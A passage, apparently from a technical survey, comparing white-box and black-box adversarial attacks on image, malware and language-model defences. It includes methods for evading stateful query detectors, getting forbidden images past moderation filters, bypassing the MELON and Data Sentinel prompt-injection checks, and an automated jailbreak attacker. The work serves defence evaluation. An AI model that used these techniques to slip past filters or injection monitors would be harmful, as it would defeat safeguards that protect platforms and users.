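Here $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the target's label for $x$, and $J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]$ is the gradient of the surrogate's output for that label. The new image lies in a direction from $x$ along which the surrogate's output changes quickly, so the target's label for it helps correct the surrogate's boundary. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

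They tested this on a digit classifier that they had trained through MetaMind, an online service that returned only labels. The classifier misclassified about 5% of unaltered test digits. One surrogate started from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn with a laptop trackpad. It classified only 67.00% of the test digits correctly, yet the target misclassified 78.72% of the attacks built on it. A surrogate that started from 150 MNIST images classified 81.20% of the digits correctly, and 84.24% of its attacks worked. In a second experiment with traffic signs, attacks built on a less accurate surrogate transferred at least as well as those built on more accurate ones. An attacker therefore needs a surrogate with weaknesses similar to the target's, which can be easier to get than an accurate copy.

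With only 800 queries, the same approach fooled a digit classifier hosted by Amazon in 96.19% of attacks and one hosted by Google in 88.94%. But these attacks were easy, because reading digits is a simple task, the models had no defence, and each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Papernot and colleagues also found an early example of a black-box attack beating a white-box one. They adversarially trained a local classifier and attacked it with a one-step gradient method, first using its own gradients and then a surrogate's.

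| Limit used in training | Limit used in the attack | Success using the target's gradients | Success using the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

When training used the smaller limit, the white-box result badly understated what an attacker without the weights could do. The researchers attributed this to gradient masking. When training used the larger limit, attacks within that limit almost never worked, with or without the weights.

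An extracted copy can also be a different type of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that neural networks and logistic regression, a simple linear method, could serve as substitutes for every type of classifier it studied except decision trees.

Copying a classifier takes more queries when the task is harder. Suya and colleagues write that the older surrogate-training methods fail on complex image classification. Newer methods generate their own inputs, but one of them used at least four million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. The attacker has to make the copy only once. If attacking each image directly took 2,000 queries, copying the classifier would use fewer queries overall after 2,000 images, provided that attacks built on the copy worked without further queries. Few of the practitioners whom Grosse and colleagues surveyed would allow that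 many queries, but some set no limit.

### How unclear assumptions distort the rankings

Black-box attackers can differ as much from one another as they do from a white-box attacker. Suya and colleagues sort them by whether they can query the target, how much each answer reveals, how much data they have, and how closely that data resembles the target's training data. They also record whether the attacker has ready-made surrogate models. Many papers compare attacks that differ in these assumptions, which can make a new attack look better than it is.

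One team had shown that its attack, ODS-RGF, needed fewer queries than an older method, Square Attack. But ODS-RGF had four surrogates and Square Attack had none. To give Square Attack the same help as simply as they could, Suya and colleagues first built transfer attacks on the surrogates, then ran Square Attack only on the images for which transfer had failed.

| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
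|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after transfer | Yes | 100% | 117 |

A defender who assumed that attackers could do no better than 1,242 queries would have overestimated the number of queries needed by a factor of about ten.

Extra information doesn't always produce a better attack. Many commercial services return scores for only a few of the most likely labels, but Suya and colleagues found just one attack designed for this case. Their own stronger attack, which uses the top score, still mostly did worse than one that ignores scores. This reflects a gap in the research rather than a real advantage in seeing less, because an attacker who can see the score could also run the label-only attack.

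Suya and colleagues found a similar problem with transfer attacks. Researchers usually give each attack the same number of steps, although a step takes much longer in some attacks than in others. When they instead gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of images, one attack overtook another that had looked slightly better, because it ran nearly twice as fast. The faster attack's success rate rose from under 20% at the usual 40 steps to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough.

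But a real attacker may not know how long to run an attack. The attacks fooled the surrogate almost immediately, while their success against the target kept rising. Against one adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the surrogate's loss went on increasing. A white-box tester can stop when the target's loss levels off, but a transfer attacker can't see that loss and has to guess.

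The surrogate's training data can give the attacker another hidden advantage. Fenaux and colleagues consider transfer the most realistic attack, because owners can keep weights secret and limit queries, and they assume that the training data is usually public. Most of the transfer attacks in Suya and colleagues' survey also assume that the surrogate's data closely matches the target's. But the survey cites evidence that success can fall substantially without that match, and an outsider attacking a private medical classifier, for example, probably wouldn't have such data.

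### Counting the queries that a defender would flag

Most studies of query attacks treat every query as equally expensive. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is wrong for security systems. Someone trying to get a forbidden image past a social media filter can upload holiday photos all day, but may lose the account after a few uploads that the filter recognises as forbidden. They propose the cost

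$$Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger additional cost of a query that the filter flags.

The binary search on the PDF scanner used four queries, and the scanner flagged two of them. The attacker could instead start at the harmless file and move towards the malicious one in steps of 1/16. They would find the same stretch of boundary after 11 queries, but the scanner would flag only the last one. Someone with only one egg would use the same method to find the highest floor from which it survives a fall, starting at the bottom and going up one floor at a time.

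Debenedetti and colleagues counted both kinds of query for several label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier, treating an image's original class as the forbidden one. The table gives the median number of queries needed to bring the altered image within an ℓ2 distance of 10 from the original.

| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
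| SIGN-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| OPT, redesigned to avoid flags | about 1.7 million | 686 |

Counting only flagged queries leaves the four existing attacks in the same order but changes which one is worth improving. OPT spends nearly all its queries measuring distances to the boundary, which an attacker can do with very few flags. SIGN-OPT and HopSkipJump use fewer queries because they check only which side of the boundary a point is on, but about half of those checks produce a flag. When Debenedetti and colleagues replaced OPT's binary searches with one-way searches, OPT went from producing the most flags of the four attacks to producing the fewest.

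We estimated the total for the redesigned attack from Debenedetti and colleagues' finding that unflagged queries rose about 352-fold. By the same rough arithmetic, it is better than HopSkipJump only if one flag is worse for the attacker than about 6,300 ordinary queries. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate the real ratio at between 1,000 and 10,000, based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, so either attack could be the better choice. They also made a version of HopSkipJump that produces even fewer flags, but it too needs hundreds of times more queries in total.

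Making more queries to get fewer flagged worked much better for RayS, which limits the change to each pixel. Debenedetti and colleagues tried RayS and their redesigned version on a commercial filter for sexual images, using 200 pictures. To reach a median change of 32/255, which is visible but leaves the content recognisable, RayS needed 225 queries, of which the filter flagged 172. The redesigned version needed 311 queries, but the filter flagged only 79. If a platform restricted each account after seven violations, as Facebook did, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25.

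Even this measure leaves out defenders who look for suspicious patterns across all of a user's queries, including unflagged ones. It also counts nothing against a transfer attack until the attacker submits it, and the attack may then fail. Training a surrogate on the filter's answers also produces flags, because the attacker has to submit some forbidden images.

### Which cost decides the outcome

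Suppose white-box attacks defeat two image filters on every picture. An outsider needs 79 flagged queries to get a picture past the first filter and 5,000 for the second. If each account can be flagged seven times, the outsider needs 12 accounts for the first filter and 715 for the second. Both filters score zero against white-box attacks, which correctly shows that each has a weakness. Whether a particular attacker can exploit that weakness depends on the price of accounts and the value of getting the picture through.

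Attackers face different limits depending on their route. A transfer attacker is limited by how closely a surrogate can match the target, and by whether a failed attempt ruins the chance of another. A query attacker is limited by the number of queries if the service charges for each one, and by the number of flags if it bans people. Extraction takes a lot of effort at the start, so it suits someone who wants to attack the same model thousands of times.

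The obstacles these attackers face can change much faster than the model. A platform can tighten its rules on bans in a day, and a new public model can give attackers a better surrogate. Some obstacles may disappear. If a phone runs a model inside secure hardware that hides the weights, its owner can still send the model as many inputs as they like and has no account to lose. The white-box score is then a much better guide to what the attacker can eventually achieve.

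### Attackers that learn

Automation changes how much human time an attack takes, which is the largest demand on attackers that query counts leave out. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) describes a language model trained to attack other language models using only their responses. Its developers trained it on 60 harmful requests and tested it on 40 others. They gave nearly all the attacks they compared the same limit of 512 responses from the target per request. The trained attacker was the strongest on most of the models, in a comparison that included a gradient attack with white-box access. It also considerably outperformed earlier methods on a commercial model protected by an undisclosed detector.

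Training such an attacker, much like extraction, takes a fixed number of responses, however many requests the attacker then handles. If training takes 50,000 responses and the attacker handles 1,000 requests, training adds 50 responses per request. The developers report that a trained attacker works on new requests and new target models without further training. Someone could therefore train it on a model they run themselves, where nobody can ban them, and contact the real target only at the end. This makes the attack more attractive to the kind of criminal Konstantin Berlin described, who wants a tool that produces many different attacks.

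The reported success rates may be too high, because human checks found that automated judges could overstate success by up to 213%. At that extreme, a reported rate of 31.3% would correspond to a true rate of 10%, and each real success would take the attacker about three times as many attempts as the published figures imply. The trained attacker still did considerably better than its strongest competitor when people judged the responses.

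## Defences built for an attacker without the weights

An attacker without the weights needs a good surrogate, a supply of queries, or both. A defender can try to deny the attacker these without removing the inputs that fool the model, for example by training the model to resist attacks built on public models or by banning users who send many similar images. Such a defence would fail a white-box test, because someone with the weights needs neither surrogates nor queries. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that it can still be worth having. Whether it is depends on what the defender keeps secret and how the defence performs against an attacker who knows everything else.

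### Keys and secret designs

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defender can rely on a secret key but not on a secret design. A good key is random, hard to guess and easy to replace. Google's work on Gmail compares several secrets that meet these conditions to different degrees.

Gmail uses a small neural network called Magika to identify an attachment's file type and choose a malware scanner for it. An attacker who changes a few bytes can get Magika to send a malicious PDF to the wrong scanner. Google had published the weights Gmail was using, so anyone could run this attack with full access to the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes attempts to protect Gmail by making its private copy differ from the public one. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the defence and could train surrogate models on similar files.

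The first defence was to retrain the network from a different random starting point. When attackers could change ten bytes, attacks built on one surrogate network succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% for an attacker with the weights. But an attacker who built each attack on many surrogates at once did almost as well as one with the weights, without needing to know the new starting point.

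The researchers then hid which parts of a file the network reads. Magika normally takes 512 bytes from the start, the middle and the end, and the private version shifted these segments by up to a few hundred bytes. An attacker who trained up to 4,096 surrogates with random shifts succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attacker could avoid much of that computation by sending probe files and using the target's classifications to narrow down the shifts.

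The defence that held up scrambles the bytes with one round of AES, a standard cipher, before they reach the network. An AES key has at least 128 bits, so an attacker can't train a surrogate for every possible key. Attacks built on 512 surrogates with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed just 20% of the time. Google now uses this defence in Gmail. Extra rounds scrambled the bytes more thoroughly but made the network much less accurate.

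The AES key is random and hard to guess, but replacing it takes work because the network learns to process bytes scrambled with one key. The key also blocks only one route of attack. The researchers found that attacking the deployed model directly worked better than transfer, and they acknowledge that an attacker with full access could still succeed.

### Randomness the attacker can't predict

A randomised defence draws a new secret for every input, so an attacker can't steal it in advance and replacing it takes no extra work. The secret is therefore an ideal key by the conditions above, but it only helps against attacks that depend on guessing it.

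Suppose the PDF scanner adds a random number between −0.10 and 0.10 to each score. The attacker knows this range but not the number. If they can move each feature by 0.20, their best file scores −0.20 before the random number is added and always passes. If they can move each feature by only 0.14, their best file scores −0.02 and passes 60% of the time. If they send it three times, there is a 94% chance that it passes at least once. They don't need to predict the number, because the same file is their best choice for every draw.

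Noise is a bigger problem for query attackers, who compare the model's answers to nearly identical inputs. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) ran Square Attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 1,000 queries per image and cut its accuracy from 96.3% to 0.2%. When they added a little random noise to every input, the classifier kept 66.2% accuracy under the same attack, though its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 89.2%.

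An attacker with more queries can repeat each one and average the answers. Halving the effect of the noise takes about four times as many queries, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 100 times as many. The noise therefore increases the number of queries an attack needs but doesn't remove the harmful inputs. It is hard to tell from a failed attack how large that increase is. Chen and colleagues, for example, could not establish the true robustness of the randomised text defences.

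### Hidden preprocessing

Most image services crop, shrink or compress a picture before classifying it. Few intend this as a defence, but it obstructs attackers who don't know about it. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured the effect on attacks that use only the model's predicted label. The table shows their results for HopSkipJump on an ImageNet classifier as average ℓ2 distances from the original image, so a larger number means a weaker attack.

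| Step before the classifier | Attacker ignores the step | Attacker allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels a side | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side by discarding pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrinking by the same amount by blending pixels | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| JPEG compression | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Shrinking by blending pixels made the attack about seven times weaker. The reason is easier to see in the method that discards pixels, which keeps about one pixel in 21. An attacker who alters the whole picture wastes most of the change on pixels that the classifier never receives. If the change is spread evenly, its ℓ2 length is √21, or about 4.6, times the length of the part that the classifier receives, and the measured distance rose by the same factor.

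An attacker who knows that a defence resizes pictures can shrink the picture first, run the attack at the smaller size, and then find the smallest change to the full-size picture that produces the same result. For JPEG compression, the attacker can steer queries towards changes that survive it. This attack needed a change of 1.5, compared with 3.6 without preprocessing, so the compression was no obstacle to an attacker who knew about it and may even have helped. Neural compression held up better but still lost much of its effect.

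The attacker can identify a service's preprocessing step by guessing and checking. Sitawarin and colleagues first find two almost identical images that the service labels differently, which takes about 40 queries. These images are so close to the decision boundary that almost any further change is likely to give them the same label. The attacker then guesses the step and alters both images in a way that the guessed step would undo. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same inputs as before and both labels stay the same. Otherwise, at least one label will probably change, and the attacker tries another guess.

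They tested this on models hosted by Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models. Finding the cropping took an average of 52 queries, and finding the JPEG setting took 70. Finding an arbitrary shrinking step took 632, but only about 49 when the attacker tried common sizes first. As with extraction, the attacker needs to make these queries only once per service.

Hidden preprocessing is therefore a secret design with few possible values, and each answer from the service helps to rule some of them out.

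### Detecting repeated queries

A query attacker usually sends long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed that a service remember past queries and look for such runs. Their detector converts each image into a short list of numbers that describes its content, then measures its distance from the most similar earlier queries. To attack their own detector, they also designed query blinding, which disguises related queries so that they no longer look alike.

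The first detector was slow, and *Blacklight* (2020) reports that it caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries because it reset itself after each detection. A persistent attacker could also carry on from other accounts. Blacklight, the detector introduced in that paper, computes short fingerprints from overlapping pieces of each image. These can be compared quickly enough to check each query against earlier ones from every account, which removes the advantage of having many accounts. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that defences of this kind reduced the success rate of leading query attacks to as low as 0%.

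Those attacks had not been designed to avoid detection. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, 2023) describes OARS, an adaptive method that can be added to existing attacks. The attacker first sends test queries to learn how the detector behaves, such as how similar two images can be before it rejects one. The attacker then chooses queries that are different enough to get through but still reveal something about the decision boundary. OARS raised the attacks' success rates from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, within what Feng considers a reasonable number of queries.

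OARS relies on rejections, since each one reveals something about the detector's limit. A service could reveal less by recording suspicious queries and acting on them later, as Facebook's spam system does. It could also reject images that are less alike, but this would affect ordinary users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), which also reports evading Blacklight with a modified Boundary Attack, gives the example of stills from a security camera, which look nearly the same for hours and might set off a similarity detector. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues that defenders can measure this trade-off reliably only against a properly adaptive attacker, since a weak attack makes a lenient limit look good enough.

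*MalProtect* (2023) describes a query detector for malware classifiers. An attack that changed a file's features at random evaded earlier detectors more than 60% of the time in most cases, but evaded MalProtect at most about 18% of the time. This is a large improvement against that attack, but an attacker who used the detector's responses to plan each query might do much better.

A white-box test can't show whether a query detector works, because the attacker searches for adversarial examples without querying the service. The useful measure is how many more queries and accounts an adaptive attacker needs when the detector is running. Detection may also slow model extraction. In Papernot and colleagues' method, each new query is a slightly altered copy of an earlier one, which is the pattern these detectors are built to flag.

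### Training against public surrogates

PubDef defends against transfer attackers who use models that anyone can download. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't train their own model or run a query attack. They treat this as a game in which the attacker picks a public surrogate and an attack method, and the defender decides how to train the target.

In a small version of the game, the defender trained four models, each against PGD attacks from a different surrogate, and chose between them at random. When both sides played optimally, the defender's accuracy was 73.0%. A single model trained on attacks from all four surrogates reached 90.4% to 96.3%, depending on which surrogate the attacker used. PubDef builds on the second approach. The defender picks one public model from each of three or four groups, such as ordinary models and adversarially trained ones, and trains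 the target model on attacks from the chosen models.

The researchers tested PubDef against 264 attacks, made by combining 24 public models with 11 attack methods. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and under the most successful of these attacks.

| Model | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
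| Best adversarially trained model of the same architecture | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef loses very little ordinary accuracy and resists these attacks far better than a model trained against white-box attacks. It was trained against only three or four of the 264 combinations. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was only 1.7 percentage points lower against the other attacks than against those used in training. Attacks built on several public models at once did no better than the best attack built on a single model.

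These figures are for the best single attack on the whole test set. An attacker who can submit several versions of the same picture would probably do better by trying a different attack each time.

White-box PGD reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack, a query attack, left PubDef with 8.8% accuracy after 1,000 queries, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained model. With random noise added to the inputs, the two scored 79.8% and 78.9%. PubDef therefore needs a second defence against query attackers, and its accuracy with the noise depends on how well the noise would withstand an attack designed around it.

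The assumption that attackers can't train a model may be the weakest part of the argument. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues accept that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate and might get past the defence. They also published their code, so an attacker could train another PubDef model on the same public models and use it as the surrogate. The Gmail researchers allowed for such an attacker, and the defences that relied only on retraining or hidden offsets failed.

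### Hidden checks in language-model systems

Some defences for language models try to stop prompt injection by hiding a test inside the system and checking how the model responds. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other text that the model reads on a user's behalf. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these defences.

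MELON protects models that can call tools, meaning other software such as an email program. It runs the model once with the user's request and records the tool calls. It then runs the model again on the same tool outputs, but replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise them. If a tool call from the first run appears again, it probably came from instructions hidden in the tool outputs, and MELON flags it.

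An automated search that used no information about MELON succeeded in 76% of attempts against a system built on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. By chance, it found injections that took effect only in the first run. An attacker with full knowledge of MELON's paper and code could look for such injections deliberately, and succeeded in 95% of attempts.

Replacing the hidden request would probably not have stopped the attacker who reached 76%, because that attacker didn't know the original. The request therefore seems a weak key, even though it is easy to replace. Keeping it secret reduced the success rate by at most 19 percentage points, which may matter little to an attacker who can make several attempts.

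Data Sentinel relies on a secret string that works somewhat like a key. Before the main model reads a text, a second model receives it with an instruction to ignore the text and repeat the string. If the second model doesn't repeat it, Data Sentinel assumes that the text contains an injection. Its designers had reported that it caught almost all attacks, including some adaptive ones.

Nasr and colleagues trained a language model to write injections that would make the main model do a different task, such as spam detection when the user had asked whether a text was positive or negative. The injections got past the check in every case, and the main model did the attacker's tasks with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The attacker didn't need to know the secret string, because the injected text only had to redirect the main model without stopping the second model from repeating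 the string. A longer or more random string therefore wouldn't have helped.

A similar defence for images has had somewhat more success. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) describes "trapdoors", weaknesses that the defender plants in a classifier to draw attacks towards them, where they are easy to recognise. Carlini designed two attacks that weakened this defence considerably. When the defender used several trapdoors and checked a random 5% of the network's neurons, attack success fell below 40%. The random choice did make attacks harder here, though many still succeeded.

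### Knowing whether a model is defended

The smallest secret a defender can keep is whether the model has a defence at all. Fenaux and colleagues used their transfer experiments to estimate how much this secret helps the defender. In their game, the attacker chooses a defended or undefended surrogate, and the defender chooses a defended or undefended target. The table shows the target's average error rate on ImageNet under the VNI-FGSM attack.

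| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

Since matching the defender's choice works best, a defender who announces a defence will face a defended surrogate and an error rate of 36.41%. A defender who keeps quiet can do slightly better by choosing at random. Let $q$ be the probability of using the undefended model. The attacker gains nothing from preferring either surrogate when

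$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q),$$

which gives $q$ = 0.215. The error rate is then 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so announcing the choice costs the defender 0.34 percentage points.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated this for nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Disclosure helped the attacker by 0.02 to 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 cases and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, disclosure made no difference on CIFAR-10 and helped the attacker by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

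These effects are small because an attacker can guess that a careful defender uses a defence. Choosing the wrong surrogate weakens the attack much more. Against a defended ImageNet model, an attacker who uses an undefended surrogate causes 6.40 points less error. Replacing the defended surrogate in this example with the most robust one also lowers the error rate against defended targets, from 36.41% to 36.05%, which is slightly more than the effect of disclosure.

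Fenaux and his co-authors conclude that transparency can conflict with security, but their game supports a narrower claim. They compare a defender who chooses at random in secret with one who must pick a single option and announce it. A defender could instead publish the odds, 21.5% undefended and 78.5% defended, and hide only the outcome of each draw. The error rate would still be 36.07%, because the attacker has no better response to those odds. In this game, the defender therefore loses nothing by disclosing the design, which is the odds, as long as the outcome of each draw is kept secret like a key.

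The game also includes only attacked images and transfer attacks. A defender who followed the recommended strategy would use an undefended model about a fifth of the time, which would be a poor choice if attackers could also send queries.

### The test these defences owe

Designers should test such defences against an adaptive attacker with all the access the threat model allows. If the defence hides a preprocessing step, the attacker should be able to query the service to identify it. If the defence is a query detector, the attacker should be able to learn from its rejections. For PubDef, the attacker should be able to train a surrogate by the published method.

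The designer also has to report what happens if the secret gets out. The two figures for MELON, 76% and 95%, are a good model for this, as is PubDef's 0% under white-box attack. With such a pair of figures, a buyer can compare the defence with one that doesn't depend on secrecy. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy against attackers without the secret, $b$ its accuracy against those who have it, and $p$ the share of attacks that come from the second group. Its average accuracy under attack is

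$$(1-p)\,a + p\,b.$$

For PubDef on CIFAR-10, $a$ is 88.6% and $b$ is zero. The adversarially trained model has an $a$ of 68.8%, and we can suppose for illustration that its $b$ is 55%. PubDef is then the better choice as long as fewer than about 26% of attacks come from people with its weights, and it makes far fewer mistakes on ordinary images. But $p$ could go from nearly zero to nearly one within days if someone posts the weights online.

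The defender therefore needs to know how to recover from a leak. Gmail's defence has an advantage here, although changing the AES key means retraining the network. After the change, the leaked network is another surrogate with the wrong key, and 512 such surrogates were of little use to the attacker. A company that retrained PubDef on the same public models would have less reason for confidence, and would have to test the new model with attacks built on the old one.

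## Evidence from image, malware and road-sign classifiers

A company that keeps its model's weights private can use white-box scores in two ways. It can pick the defence with the best score, which works if outsiders also find that defence the hardest to attack. It can also use the score to forecast how often outsiders will succeed, which works only if they succeed about as often as white-box attackers. If outsiders succeeded a third as often as white-box attackers on every model, the ranking of the defences would be right, but the forecast success rates would be three times too high.

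Even the ranking of defences by white-box results can be wrong for other attackers, as it is for PubDef, but PubDef was designed to resist transfer attacks. Designers more often want their defences to survive white-box tests, and several groups have since attacked such defences without using the weights.

### Nine defended models on ImageNet

Djilani and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They ran AutoAttack and 14 black-box attacks on nine defended image classifiers from RobustBench, using ImageNet pictures and changing no pixel by more than 4/255.

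The first tests used a single network, ResNet50, with and without adversarial training. Two strong black-box attacks, TREMBA and BASES, fooled the version without adversarial training on 89.56% and 81.08% of images respectively. Both attacks combine surrogate models with queries to the target. TREMBA trains a network to generate promising changes to an image, then uses the target's answers to search among them. BASES attacks ten surrogates at once and uses the target's answers to set each one's weight.

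Against the adversarially trained version, TREMBA's success rate fell to 3.56% and BASES's to 2.83%. Quadrupling the budget raised TREMBA's rate to only 5.24%, while BASES's slipped to 2.56%. AutoAttack fooled the same defended network 43.84% of the time.

The next table gives attack success rates for seven of the nine defended models. Square is the Square Attack with 1,000 queries per image. DI-FGSM is a transfer attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step to make the result depend less on the particular surrogate. The surrogates for TREMBA and DI-FGSM had no defence.

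| Defended model | AutoAttack | Square | TREMBA | DI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.06% | 1.41% |
| ResNet50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 3.56% | 2.20% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.22% | 1.99% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.34% | 0.90% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 8.71% | 1.14% | 0.63% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.25% | 0.85% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.47% | 0.74% |

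The white-box success rate is a poor predictor of the success rates of all three black-box attacks. AutoAttack succeeds about 2.5 to 3.1 times as often as Square, 12 to 24 times as often as TREMBA, and 20 to 43 times as often as DI-FGSM. A defender could estimate Square's success rate fairly well by dividing AutoAttack's by three, but no single divisor works for TREMBA or DI-FGSM.

### How well the rankings agree

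To compare the rankings, we can number the models from the most to the least vulnerable under each attack and compute Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. The result is 1 if the two attacks put the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. With seven models, the denominator is 7 × 48 = 336.

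| Attack | Models whose rank differs from AutoAttack's | Sum of $d^2$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | None | 0 | 1.00 |
| TREMBA | ConvNeXt-B by 1, Swin-B by 2, ConvNeXt-L by 3 | 14 | 0.75 |
| DI-FGSM | ResNet18 and Swin-B by 2; ResNet50, WideResNet50-2, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L by 1 | 12 | 0.79 |

These figures support white-box rankings less strongly than they appear to, because the seven models fall into two groups that are easy to tell apart. The three ResNets had standard adversarial training. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained the other four for *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, combining adversarial training with pretraining, heavy data augmentation and weight averaging. Every attack in the table succeeds more often on each ResNet than on any of the other four. That alone guarantees a correlation of at least 0.5, even for an attack that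 reverses AutoAttack's order within both groups.

Within the groups, the rankings agree much less. ResNet18 is the weakest of the three ResNets against AutoAttack but the strongest against DI-FGSM. Noise doesn't explain this, because DI-FGSM's success rate varied by only 0.02 points on ResNet18 and 0.10 on ResNet50 over three runs with different random seeds. A likely reason is that the surrogate was an undefended WideResNet50-2, which resembles the two larger ResNets more closely than it does ResNet18.

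Many of the gaps between the four newer models are too small to rank them. AutoAttack's success rates on Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L differ by 0.03 percentage points, or one or two images in 5,000. Square's rates on the same two models are 8.65% and 8.56%, with standard deviations of 0.11 and 0.04 points, so another run could easily reverse their order. If further runs reordered the four newer models under Square, its perfect correlation could fall as low as 0.64.

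The agreement between Square and AutoAttack is also partly due to overlap, because Square is the last of AutoAttack's four attacks. An image that Square breaks will usually count as a success for AutoAttack too. But AutoAttack succeeds far more often than Square alone, so most of its successes come from the gradient attacks, yet the two rankings still agree.

### The ensemble that changes the picture

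The seven-model comparison leaves out two models for which Djilani and colleagues report results against AutoAttack, TREMBA and the transfer attacks, but not Square. One is a small vision transformer, which performs much as expected from its white-box score. The other is an ensemble that mixes the outputs of an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one to resist attacks without losing accuracy on unaltered images.

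On the leaderboard, the ensemble is second with 58.50% robust accuracy, behind Swin-L at 59.56%. In Djilani and colleagues' own tests, it had the lowest AutoAttack success rate of the nine models, at 25.48%. Yet DI-FGSM fooled it 2.65% of the time, more often than any other defended model, and BASES fooled it 4.77% of the time, compared with 2.36% for ResNet18. A defender who relied on the white-box ranking would have chosen the ensemble over ResNet18, and both attacks would have succeeded more often.

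With the small transformer included and the ensemble left out, the correlation with AutoAttack is 0.83 for both DI-FGSM and TREMBA. Adding the ensemble, which brings the total to nine models, lowers the correlation to 0.28 for DI-FGSM and 0.63 for TREMBA.

Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ensemble is vulnerable because one of its two networks is ordinary. An attacker with undefended surrogates produces changes that fool ordinary networks. AutoAttack has to fool the ensemble itself, which is hard because the other network is adversarially trained. If this explanation is right, the ensemble's weakness should disappear when the attacker uses defended surrogates.

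The results also depend on how much the attacker may change each pixel. With a limit of 16/255, DI-FGSM succeeds on 7.67% of images against the ensemble and 13.5% against ResNet18, so the two models return to their white-box order. Across all nine models, the correlation between DI-FGSM at 16/255 and AutoAttack at 4/255 rises to 0.72. At 4/255, DI-FGSM succeeds so rarely that a few dozen images can decide a model's rank.

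### Giving the attacker a defended surrogate

Djilani and colleagues next gave the attacker better surrogates. For attacks that use a single surrogate, they replaced an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 with an adversarially trained one. For BASES, they used defended surrogates, including Swin-B. The table compares the results for BASES and MI-FGSM, a transfer attack that carries part of each step's direction into the next.

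| Target | AutoAttack | MI-FGSM, ordinary surrogate | MI-FGSM, defended surrogate | BASES, ordinary surrogates | BASES, defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 50.53% | 0.98% | 12.44% | 2.36% | 11.95% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 0.51% | 8.94% | 1.26% | 12.55% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 0.60% | 9.67% | 1.16% | 12.02% |
| Ensemble | 25.48% | 2.00% | 7.59% | 4.77% | 11.77% |

The MI-FGSM results support the explanation for the ensemble's weakness. The attack succeeds more often on the ensemble than on any other target in the table when it uses an ordinary surrogate, but least often on the ensemble when it uses a defended one. Switching to the defended surrogate raises the attack's rank correlation with AutoAttack over these four targets from −0.4 to 0.8. Four models are too few for a precise figure, but only the surrogate differs between the two results.

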